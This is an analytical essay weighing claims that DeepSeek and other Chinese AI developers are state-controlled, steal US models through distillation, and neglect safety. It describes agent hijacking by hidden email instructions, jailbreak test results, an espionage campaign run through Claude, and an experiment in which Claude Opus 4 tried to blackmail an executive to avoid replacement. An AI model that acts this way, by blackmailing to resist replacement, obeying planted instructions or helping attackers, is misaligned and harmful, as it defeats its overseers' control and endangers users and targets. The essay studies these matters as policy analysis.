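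Beijing's ability to stop engineers' children from leaving the country gives it a great deal of leverage over the engineers, but the restrictions mainly show that it fears losing these people, not what it tells them to build. InternetUA also relayed a Gizmodo report that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. If DeepSeek did this, it was acting against Beijing's wishes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing directs its decisions.

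Control may also vary over time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in which the party loosens its hold on technology companies when it feels behind and tightens control when it feels strong. Carnegie thought DeepSeek's success had brought that cycle to a turning point. The next year's travel limits fit the pattern.

There is no good public evidence that the Chinese government chooses DeepSeek's research, release dates or customers. OpenAI therefore had no basis for calling the company "state-controlled" without qualification, and the events of 2026 provide only a partial basis. The state does directly regulate the answers DeepSeek's models give about Chinese politics, so the phrase fits that part of the company's work.

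### What the committee and the State Department alleged

*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, covertly alters answers to suit the CCP, very probably copied American models through distillation, and appears to use restricted Nvidia chips. These four findings do not include a finding that the Chinese government makes DeepSeek's decisions.

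That claim appeared in the press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). Its "Foreign Control" section said that a "CCP-linked company" owned and operated DeepSeek and was ideologically aligned with Xi Jinping Thought. It also misspelled Liang's name. Brazil found a reference to Xi Jinping Thought in Hangzhou's 2021 plan for its AI industry, but such references are routine in Chinese official documents and are little evidence of Liang's politics.

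China Mobile is the military company in the committee's finding on data. According to CyberScoop, the committee said that DeepSeek collects chat histories, device details and typing rhythms and sends them through China Mobile's infrastructure. But the committee acknowledged in its full report that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed", a caution missing from the summary and press release. China Mobile has since become a DeepSeek shareholder, so the committee's concern has a stronger basis than it did in April 2025.

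In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations that went beyond making its models available to download, and that it was sharing user information with the surveillance authorities (Taipei Times, 2025). The official also said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers, and had provided services to military research institutes. Reuters could not verify the records.

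The procurement count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a military office can ask a contractor to install an open-weight model without DeepSeek's involvement. The same is true of the claim in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *The Select* (2025) that military institutes had used DeepSeek's tools to write code. If DeepSeek provides services to the military directly, Washington has a sound reason to treat it as a military supplier, but "willingly" would still describe a contractor more than a company under orders. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that same month. The allegation is plausible but unproven, because the official spoke anonymously and published no evidence.

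### What the government's tests show

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them with three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some its own. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, summarized the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

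Some tests examined agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of DeepSeek's models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. R1-0528's safeguards were also much easier to bypass with carefully worded prompts.

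On censorship, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models did. The ratio does not show how common such answers were. The committee's press release claimed that DeepSeek altered "more than 85%" of its responses to suppress content on topics such as Taiwan and human rights. That figure presumably refers to a set of politically sensitive questions rather than all responses, since most people ask chatbots about other things.

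These findings are good reasons not to build an agent on R1, but poor evidence of who runs DeepSeek. CAISI compared one Chinese developer with two American ones and included no model from France, South Korea or another Chinese company, so its results cannot distinguish Chinese state influence from a small company's neglect of security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", which would also apply to the untested French models.

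The hijacking results do not suggest sabotage either. A saboteur would want a flaw that only they could exploit, but anyone can exploit a model that obeys instructions in a stranger's email. OpenAI had asked the federal government to test foreign models for back doors, and NIST's key findings do not include one. This is mildly reassuring, but such tests could miss a well-hidden trigger.

DeepSeek's censorship shows state influence, because Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Those rules apply to every developer that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, not only to DeepSeek.

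### What Chinese law requires

Discussion of whether the Chinese state can compel companies to cooperate usually centers on the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organizations.

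Two other laws deal with data more directly. The Cybersecurity Law, also in force since 2017, requires network operators to give technical support to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organizations to cooperate when those agencies collect data for the same purposes, though the agencies must follow "strict approval" procedures.

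Lawyers disagree about how far these duties extend. In a 2018 opinion that Huawei submitted to the US telecommunications regulator, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law lets the government order a manufacturer to plant back doors. They read the words "in accordance with the law" and the protections in Article 8 as real limits. Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that the wording matters little, because a company could not count on a Chinese court to protect it from the party.

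The Zhong Lun lawyers and Clarke may both be right, since the lawyers were describing what the statutes authorize and Clarke was describing what happens to a company that refuses. A customer deciding whether to trust DeepSeek should care more about Clarke's point.

OpenAI's claim about user data is therefore correct, though Lehane should have named the laws. The Internet Governance Project attacked a much stronger claim, that every Chinese company hands over all its data. OpenAI's claim that the party "could" compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models is also fairly well supported, provided it refers to political power rather than clear statutory power. No public evidence shows that the party has done so.

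The claim that DeepSeek trains systems "for the CCP's use" is the weakest of the legal claims. DeepSeek may well train on what users type, as many AI companies do, but it publishes its main models for anyone to use. Both the CCP and Microsoft, which hosts the models for its customers, benefit from them.

### DeepSeek's service and its downloadable models

*OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models* (Wiggers, 2025) lists Microsoft, Amazon and the search company Perplexity among the companies that run DeepSeek's open models on their own infrastructure. The risks of using DeepSeek's models depend heavily on who operates them.

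| Risk | DeepSeek's app or online service | Downloaded weights on another company's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing demands users' data | Yes; DeepSeek holds the data | No, unless the operator sends data to China |
| DeepSeek changes the model under orders | Yes, at any time | Only in a new version that the operator chooses to install |
| Someone planted a flaw before release | Possible | Possible |
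| Outsiders hijack an agent | Yes | Yes, unless the operator adds protection |
| Political censorship | In the model and in filters around it | Some remains in the model, but retraining can reduce it |

Brazil reported that DeepSeek censored sensitive answers when people used it online but not when they ran copies on their own machines, though Brazil noted that others had found censorship in the weights too. Perplexity released a version of R1 in February 2025 that it had retrained to remove the censorship. Users of DeepSeek's own app cannot remove it this way.

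China's data laws are therefore a much stronger reason to restrict the app than to ban the weights. The argument for banning the weights has to rely on the possibility of a hidden flaw.

### Do other Chinese developers fit the phrase better?

WireScreen's ownership figures for DeepSeek and several of its rivals show that the Chinese state's stake in DeepSeek was unusually small in August 2026, before the company's autumn funding round.

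| Company | Largest holder or controlling group | State holding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, 81.6% | 0.28% |
| Moonshot | Founder Yang Zhilin, 51.8% | 18.1%, spread over 18 government bodies |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together, 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |

None of the 18 government bodies appears on Moonshot's list of shareholders. WireScreen found them by tracing who owns the funds and partnerships on that list. The largest holding is the national pension fund's, at 7.4%. An investor in a venture fund normally has no say in how the fund votes, so these holdings give the government a financial interest in Moonshot but no obvious control. The term "state-funded" describes Moonshot more accurately than it did DeepSeek, but "state-controlled" does not.

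Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua, a public university, and was on a US government restriction list by February 2025. StepFun, a Shanghai developer, might fit OpenAI's phrase more closely, because state investment vehicles joined its January 2026 funding round. WireScreen could not yet determine their shares.

Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is publicly traded. It also co-founded Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, with the provincial government. In June 2026 the Pentagon named Alibaba and Baidu among the companies it believes are helping China's military, according to Space War's *Pentagon says Alibaba, Baidu and other tech firms aiding China's military*. Liu (2026) reported in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* that both companies strongly rejected the label.

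Alibaba's history also shows why shareholdings are a poor guide to Beijing's power over a company. In 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Within days they had halted the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. Beijing did this without needing a controlling stake in Ant, and it could exert similar power over DeepSeek without one.

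### Is the power to compel enough?

OpenAI's defenders can reply that these ownership details don't matter, because OpenAI's warning depends only on whether Beijing could give DeepSeek orders. Security officials usually get proof that a rival has used such a power too late, so they have to plan for what the rival could do.

The principle is sensible, but on its own it would also cover American companies. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, US agencies can secretly require American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that those providers store in other countries. In 2020, the European Union's highest court struck down a data-transfer agreement with the United States, largely because of American surveillance law.

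The US government has also tried to make a company alter its product. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would weaken the security of an iPhone. Apple publicly refused and challenged the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. It is very hard to imagine DeepSeek publicly refusing and challenging an order from China's Ministry of State Security. This is the most important difference between the two systems, and it supports OpenAI's argument.

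It is less reassuring to foreigners, who have weaker protections under American surveillance law than Americans do. The US government also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026. A German power company that rejected every supplier subject to orders from a foreign government would have to reject OpenAI's online service as well as DeepSeek's.

So the argument needs two more premises: that the government is hostile, and that its companies cannot realistically refuse it. American officials can reasonably accept both about China, especially since Chinese state hackers have already broken into American infrastructure. But OpenAI was also asking for bans in other countries. Officials in India or Brazil may agree that DeepSeek could not refuse Beijing and still be unsure whether China or the United States is more likely to use its companies against them.

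Beijing can compel any company in China, so even for Americans, that power doesn't justify singling out DeepSeek. The case for doing so has to depend on what customers use its models for, and it is much stronger for critical infrastructure than for students' homework.

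## Do copying and hacking show what Beijing intends?

From late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI could show Washington their own records of what Chinese companies and hackers had done with their models. These records are better evidence than a safety test of R1, but they show what Beijing intends only if four things are true: the act happened, the named company or group did it, the Chinese state directed it, and that direction reveals a national aim.

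### The distillation accusations

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, which requires access to that model but no break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using distillation to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

OpenAI reported activity by accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" in a February 12, 2026 memo to the House Select Committee, according to The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. Just Security summarized the charge as developing ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* reported that OpenAI acknowledged legitimate uses of distillation but objected to "imitation frontier AI models". Google complained of similar copying the same day but did not name any group.

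Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The company expressed "high confidence" in each attribution, based on IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same users.

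| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | Specific grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Under 1% | Request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | About 21% | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fit its public product plans |

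DeepSeek, the company Washington talks about most, accounted for the smallest share by far. It may have relied more on OpenAI's models, whose traffic Anthropic cannot see.

### What Washington added, and Beijing's reply

In April 2026 the White House accused mostly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July it accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from American models since 2024. They believed the Chinese government was "likely"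 aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They also listed the models each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

Chinese officials reply that distillation is a standard technique. They had told American officials this in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They also said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The day after the advisory, the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. It said American companies distill Chinese models too, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese firms, as Xinhua's *China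 firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported.

This reply largely doesn't address the complaint, which is about companies that secretly copy a competitor's product against its terms. Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", and Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, called its legitimate forms vital to open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). An American company that distills R1 doesn't violate DeepSeek's terms, because the license expressly allows it.

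The ministry has a stronger case on the law. Reuters noted that distillation is not illegal. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described what the American companies found as a breach of contract. She thought that copying a competitor's training data this way could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. The American companies might therefore win a legal argument that this was "theft", but they have not established it.

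### Did the named companies do it?

Toner called the evidence that Chinese companies extract capabilities from American models "strong". She has no obvious reason to favor OpenAI, since she was on the board that fired Altman in 2023.

Some of the evidence comes from more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents that Reuters reviewed. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using two OpenAI models to generate training material for smaller versions of Qwen, Alibaba's model. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to train a Qwen model further. These researchers published their work openly, which suggests they did not think they had anything to hide. Their papers confirm that the practice is common but do not show that anyone used fraudulent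 accounts.

DeepSeek has partly denied this. In material published with the *Nature* version of its R1 paper in September 2025, it wrote that web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not included such text on purpose. The denial covers the base model behind R1, not what DeepSeek's staff may have done later, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim to have traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers.

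Outsiders cannot check that claim, because Anthropic has not published the account data. The advisory makes it more credible, since intelligence agencies have other sources. But the agencies may also have relied on what American companies told them. The named companies very likely trained on the outputs of American models, but how much each took is less certain.

### How much does copying explain?

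The agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner also thought distillation was unlikely to be the primary factor. She pointed out that it can speed up or skip some stages of building a model, but can't be used to steal a whole one.

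Anthropic's own figures are closer to the official's view. Chhabra estimated that the American lead would be about 18 months without distillation, rather than six to nine, which implies that copying has removed at least half of it. But he did not explain how he separated the effect of copying from that of good engineering, and separating them would be very difficult from outside.

The volume of copied text does not settle the question. "Billions of tokens" is little compared with the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and even 100 billion would be less than 1% of that. But a few thousand well-chosen examples can noticeably improve an already trained model's reasoning, so a small amount of copied text could have a large effect.

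### Did the state direct it?

The advisory is the strongest official statement about Beijing's role, but the agencies claimed only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the practice, not that it ordered it. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but do not instruct companies to distill American models.

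According to CyberScoop, the agencies also took the scale of the copying as a sign that it is a critical part of China's industrial policy. The scale shows that copying matters to the companies, but they would have good reason to do this much of it without any policy. They are short of chips, and a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. During its copying campaign, MiniMax behaved like a company in a hurry, moving nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

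Anthropic reported one finding that does involve the state: DeepSeek had used Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics. Chinese rules require this, so the government created the need, but that does not mean it told DeepSeek to use Claude.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, skipped this step when he responded to OpenAI's memo. OpenAI's evidence was about DeepSeek's employees, but he called the copying part of "the CCP's playbook: steal, copy, and kill", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

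The state's role is clearer when its own researchers do the copying. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), another Reuters investigation, drew on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train systems meant to advance China's defense capabilities. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* reports that these were small systems the researchers could run locally. This is good evidence that the Chinese military benefits from American models, but it does not show that anyone in the military gave orders to Moonshot or MiniMax.

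If Beijing had ordered all the copying and hacking, that would show that China's leaders want better AI and think American models are a quick way to get it. They would want that whether they aimed to dominate the world or only to catch up, protect themselves from American sanctions or modernize their factories. Copying is therefore little help in telling which of these aims they have.

### The espionage campaign

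Hackers who work for a government are better evidence of its intentions than companies competing for customers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, although Claude sometimes fabricated results, such as login details that did not work.

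Anthropic could see the activity on its own service, so there is little reason to doubt that it happened. The attribution is harder to judge. Anthropic described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and an intelligence service might well choose such targets. But Anthropic published no grounds for linking the group to China or to any government, whereas three months later it listed its grounds for naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Investigators often withhold such details so that hackers can't learn from them, so the omission doesn't count heavily against Anthropic, but readers have to trust the company on the attribution. Republican House committee chairmen wrote to Anthropic and Google because of the report. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) described it as a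 "high confidence" assessment.

"State-sponsored" can also mean several things. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese contractor. They said the company hacked some targets at the Chinese government's request and others on its own initiative, then tried to sell the government what it had stolen. Anthropic did not say whether GTG-1002 was an agency, a contractor or something else.

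Anthropic described GTG-1002 as collecting intelligence. If the attribution is correct, the campaign shows that the Chinese state, or people working for it, spies on foreign governments and companies, as most large powers do. The National Security Agency, for example, broke into Huawei's servers, according to documents Edward Snowden leaked. Volt Typhoon, the Chinese operation that Chhabra described to the Senate, is stronger evidence of hostile intentions, because malicious software in a power grid is useful mainly for sabotage.

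### "A feature, not a flaw"

OpenAI's boldest inference from conduct to intention came in March 2025, almost a year before the distillation reports. The company concluded from the answers of DeepSeek's models that the party views violations of American intellectual property rights "as a feature, not a flaw". OpenAI did not base this claim about a national aim on any act of copying.

The Cisco post linked in that passage describes a test of R1 on 50 harmful prompts from a standard collection, using an automated program that tries to get around a model's safeguards. The program succeeded every time with R1, 26% of the time with OpenAI's o1, and between 36% and 96% of the time with the other models, all American, according to SecurityWeek. R1 therefore failed on only two more prompts than the weakest American model tested. That gap is poor evidence of the party's attitude to property, and Cisco's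 researchers suggested a technical explanation for R1's failures, that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods may have compromised its safety mechanisms. The test also measured how well a model resists an attack, which is different from how "willingly" it helps.

OpenAI could make a better case for the sentence today, because American officials have since raised the copying with Chinese regulators, who defended the technique and promised nothing. That suggests Beijing tolerates the practice, at least while it helps Chinese companies. But calling the violations "a feature" implies that Beijing also regards them as part of how its system should work.

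Toner cited a case with a closer link to the Chinese state. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential information, much of it about Google's AI chips. Prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or someone acting for it, but they did not have to prove what Beijing intended.

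### From copying to chip controls

Anthropic used its distillation findings to argue for export controls. It wrote that people who do not know about the copying "incorrectly" take Chinese progress as evidence that the controls do not work. It also argued that large-scale copying requires advanced chips, so restricting chips also limits copying.

The first argument is a sound reply to critics of chip controls. If Chinese developers made part of their progress by distilling Claude, that part is not evidence that clever engineers can do without chips. But the argument does not show that tighter controls would achieve much. The more of Chinese developers' progress distillation explains, the more the American lead depends on who can use American models, which chip controls do not govern.

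The argument that copying takes chips is weaker. Claude produces its answers on computers that Anthropic owns or rents, so the copier needs chips only to train on the results. Ordinary training on copied answers uses little text and little computing power. Anthropic is more persuasive about reinforcement learning, the method behind R1. It reported that developers used Claude to create tasks and grade answers, and training a model on those tasks takes a lot of chips. Tighter chip controls would therefore hinder some kinds of distillation but also give developers short of chips more reason to copy.

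Others drew the same connection to chips. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, took OpenAI's memo as evidence that China relies on distillation to get around the chip controls. In a later report, the House Select Committee on the CCP treated China's acquisition of chipmaking tools, chips and models as a single problem. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai predicted that Washington would use the distillation charge to extend export controls and sanctions to models and algorithms. On November 16, 2026, Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips.

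Some of the proposed remedies fit the problem better. Toner wanted the government to share intelligence about threats and help companies monitor misuse of their models. The FDD brief recommended more support for NIST, the understaffed standards agency. Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on new accounts and was sharing what it found with other labs and cloud providers. These measures would be just as useful against a French or American copier, so they can be adopted without first settling what Beijing wants.

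The espionage report gives even less support for chip controls, because the hackers used an American model running on American companies' computers and did not need advanced chips of their own. Anthropic did not claim that the report supported chip controls, and asked instead for better detection, stronger safeguards and more sharing of threat information.

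## Are Chinese developers and regulators indifferent to AI safety?

In March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the White House that DeepSeek's R1 model would help people do dangerous things. Anthropic soon added that DeepSeek had no public safety policy. The first claim is about a model and the second is about a company. It is easy to infer a third, that the Chinese government doesn't care whether AI is safe. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a conscientious developer can release a model with poor safeguards, and a government can worry about AI while its companies do little.

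Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said outright that the Chinese government is indifferent to AI safety, but two Anthropic leaders came close. Amodei told ChinaTalk that American officials had tried to discuss AI safety with Beijing, and that as he understood it there "wasn't that much interest from the Chinese side". He added that he had not been in the room and hoped the interest would grow. Beijing had shown some interest, through two steps that place no obligations on Chinese labs. It signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warns that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, and in November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

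Clark went further in testimony to the House Select Committee (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, June 2025). He described an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, after learning it would be replaced, tried to blackmail the executive responsible. He said of such risks, "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". He may have meant only that Americans have no say over Chinese labs, which is true. If he meant that the Chinese can't manage such risks themselves, his example was an American model and he gave no evidence for the claim.

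### The test OpenAI cited

The Cisco test that OpenAI linked to its claim about fraud and theft measured resistance to jailbreaking, which means wording a harmful request so that it gets past a model's safeguards. Cisco's researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400, and spent less than $50 on the test. The score is the share of requests that got through, so a higher score means weaker resistance.

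| Model | Developer | Share that got through | Requests out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 64% | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% | 13 |

Cisco published the American models' scores in a chart, but other coverage reported them incompletely and sometimes wrongly. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives the figures for Claude and o1. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gives Llama's, along with 86% for a "GPT 1.5 Pro", which does not exist and is evidently GPT-4o. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* gives the figures for GPT-4o and Gemini but reports them as the share of requests each model *blocked*. That can't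 be right, because attacks on GPT-4o would then have succeeded only 14% of the time, and SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* puts the success rate for every model other than R1 and o1 between 36% and 96%. A congressional aide who relied on CSIS would have thought GPT-4o very safe when it had failed on 43 requests out of 50.

In March 2025, OpenAI cited this test as evidence of how the Chinese Communist Party thinks. GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT and the one most OpenAI customers used, had also failed it badly. CX Today observed at the time that R1 had not done considerably worse than GPT-4o or Llama. The large gap in the table separates Claude and o1 from the other models, and both groups include models from American companies.

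The test also doesn't match OpenAI's claim well. Cisco says the requests covered cybercrime, misinformation, illegal activities and general harm, but does not mention identity fraud or intellectual property theft. The test is fair evidence that R1 had very weak safeguards, but it barely supports the comparison OpenAI drew from it.

### Twenty-four questions about biological weapons

In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic reported that in its own tests R1 had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording was plainly malicious. It did not say how many questions it asked. It used the finding to argue that the government should be able to test any powerful model quickly, whether foreign or domestic.

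In the same passage, Anthropic wrote that R1 did not have capabilities of direct relevance to national security. This matters because a model is dangerous only if it both complies with harmful requests and is capable of helping. One that answers every question about pathogens but gets most of them wrong would be little use to a terrorist. Anthropic was more worried about the abilities of its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which showed "concerning improvements" in supporting parts of biological weapons development. The American model was therefore more capable, and its refusals limited the danger.

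Clark gave figures for both points in June, when he was asking Congress for stronger export controls and more federal testing. On a set of evaluations about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the original R1 scored about 17 points out of 100 and the May update, R1-0528, about 22. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 and Claude Sonnet 4 over 80. The exception was the hardest questions in one evaluation about weaponization, where the R1 models beat the newest Claude models and all of them beat human experts. Clark called this interesting and moved on, though it fits poorly with the assurance Anthropic gave in March.

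Anthropic measured willingness to answer with its 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, all of which specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused 4 of them (17%), while the two Claude 4 models refused 13 (54%) and 12 (50%).

In September, Clark repeated the counts in his written answers to Representative Haley Stevens. Stevens had assumed in her question that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark did not correct her, although Claude had answered half the questions. His figures support the weaker claim that Claude refused about three times as often as R1-0528.

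The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If two models were equally likely to refuse and each was asked 24 questions, a gap of eight or more refusals would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

Clark also told the committee in June that R1-0528 fell well below "the expected 50% refusal threshold". The two Claude models barely met that threshold, refusing 13 and 12 of the 24 questions. He did not explain who expected 50%, or why. A sensible reason would be that vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions as people who want to build a weapon, so a model that refused all 24 would be of little use to biologists. But if so, some of the answers were harmless. Anthropic had good reason not to publish the questions, but a count of refusals is hard to interpret without knowing which ones each model answered.

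Stevens asked how urgent the threat was. Clark replied that the R1 models did not create "materially new national security risks", implying the threat was not yet very urgent.

### The widest gap

The US government's own test produced the most lopsided result, 94% against 8%. NIST reported it in September 2025, and Anthropic later cited it in *2028*.

| Test of 2025 | How the testers asked | DeepSeek's model complied | American models complied |
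|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, January | Automated jailbreaks | 100% (R1) | 26% to 96% |
| Anthropic, published June | Direct questions about biological weapons | 83% (R1-0528) | 46% and 50% |
| CAISI, September | A common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |

The tests differ too much to compare the rows exactly, but DeepSeek's results hardly vary, while the American results range from 8% to 96% depending on the models and the questions. It is well established that R1 and its update had weak safeguards, because a security company, a rival and a government agency all found this. It is much less clear that American models in general had strong safeguards.

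Some of CAISI's wider gap probably reflects progress, since the American models it evaluated included GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August. Some may also come from how CAISI ran the tests. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI used downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, so its results leave out any filters that DeepSeek puts around its online service. That is the right way to test a model for people who plan to download it, but the results are less informative about DeepSeek's app.

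American developers did not all improve together, either. In 2026, Cisco tested 15 closed models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Single attempts to get around their safeguards succeeded 2% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 65% with the least resistant. When the attackers kept the conversation going, their success rate rose by about 9 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.5, to 11%, and by more than 54 points with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a version of xAI's Grok. Buyers can therefore infer very little about how well a model resists misuse from the fact that it is American.

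### Chinese models in 2026

Nearly all the evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic gave Washington in 2025 was about one developer's models from the first half of that year. Later Chinese models are harder to summarize.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused every harmful request that testers made directly, according to *Security Stress Test* (2026), published by the research group FAR.AI. DeepSeek had evidently trained it to refuse. But when the testers tried to get around those refusals, they succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested, and the model kept nearly all its skill in biology, chemistry and coding. V4 Pro would therefore look far better than R1-0528 on a test like Anthropic's, which used direct questions, but might look no better on one like CAISI's.

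Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, did somewhat better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), the model refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. Legitimate security researchers do this kind of work too, so refusing such requests can also hinder them. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

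Two weeks later, British and American testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so the assessment can't show whether Chinese or American models refuse more. The findings on Kimi K3's abilities are more worrying. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no defenders, and the best American models got much further on average. Still, R1's poor safeguards mattered little in 2025 because R1 could do so little harm, and weak safeguards matter more as Chinese models become more capable.

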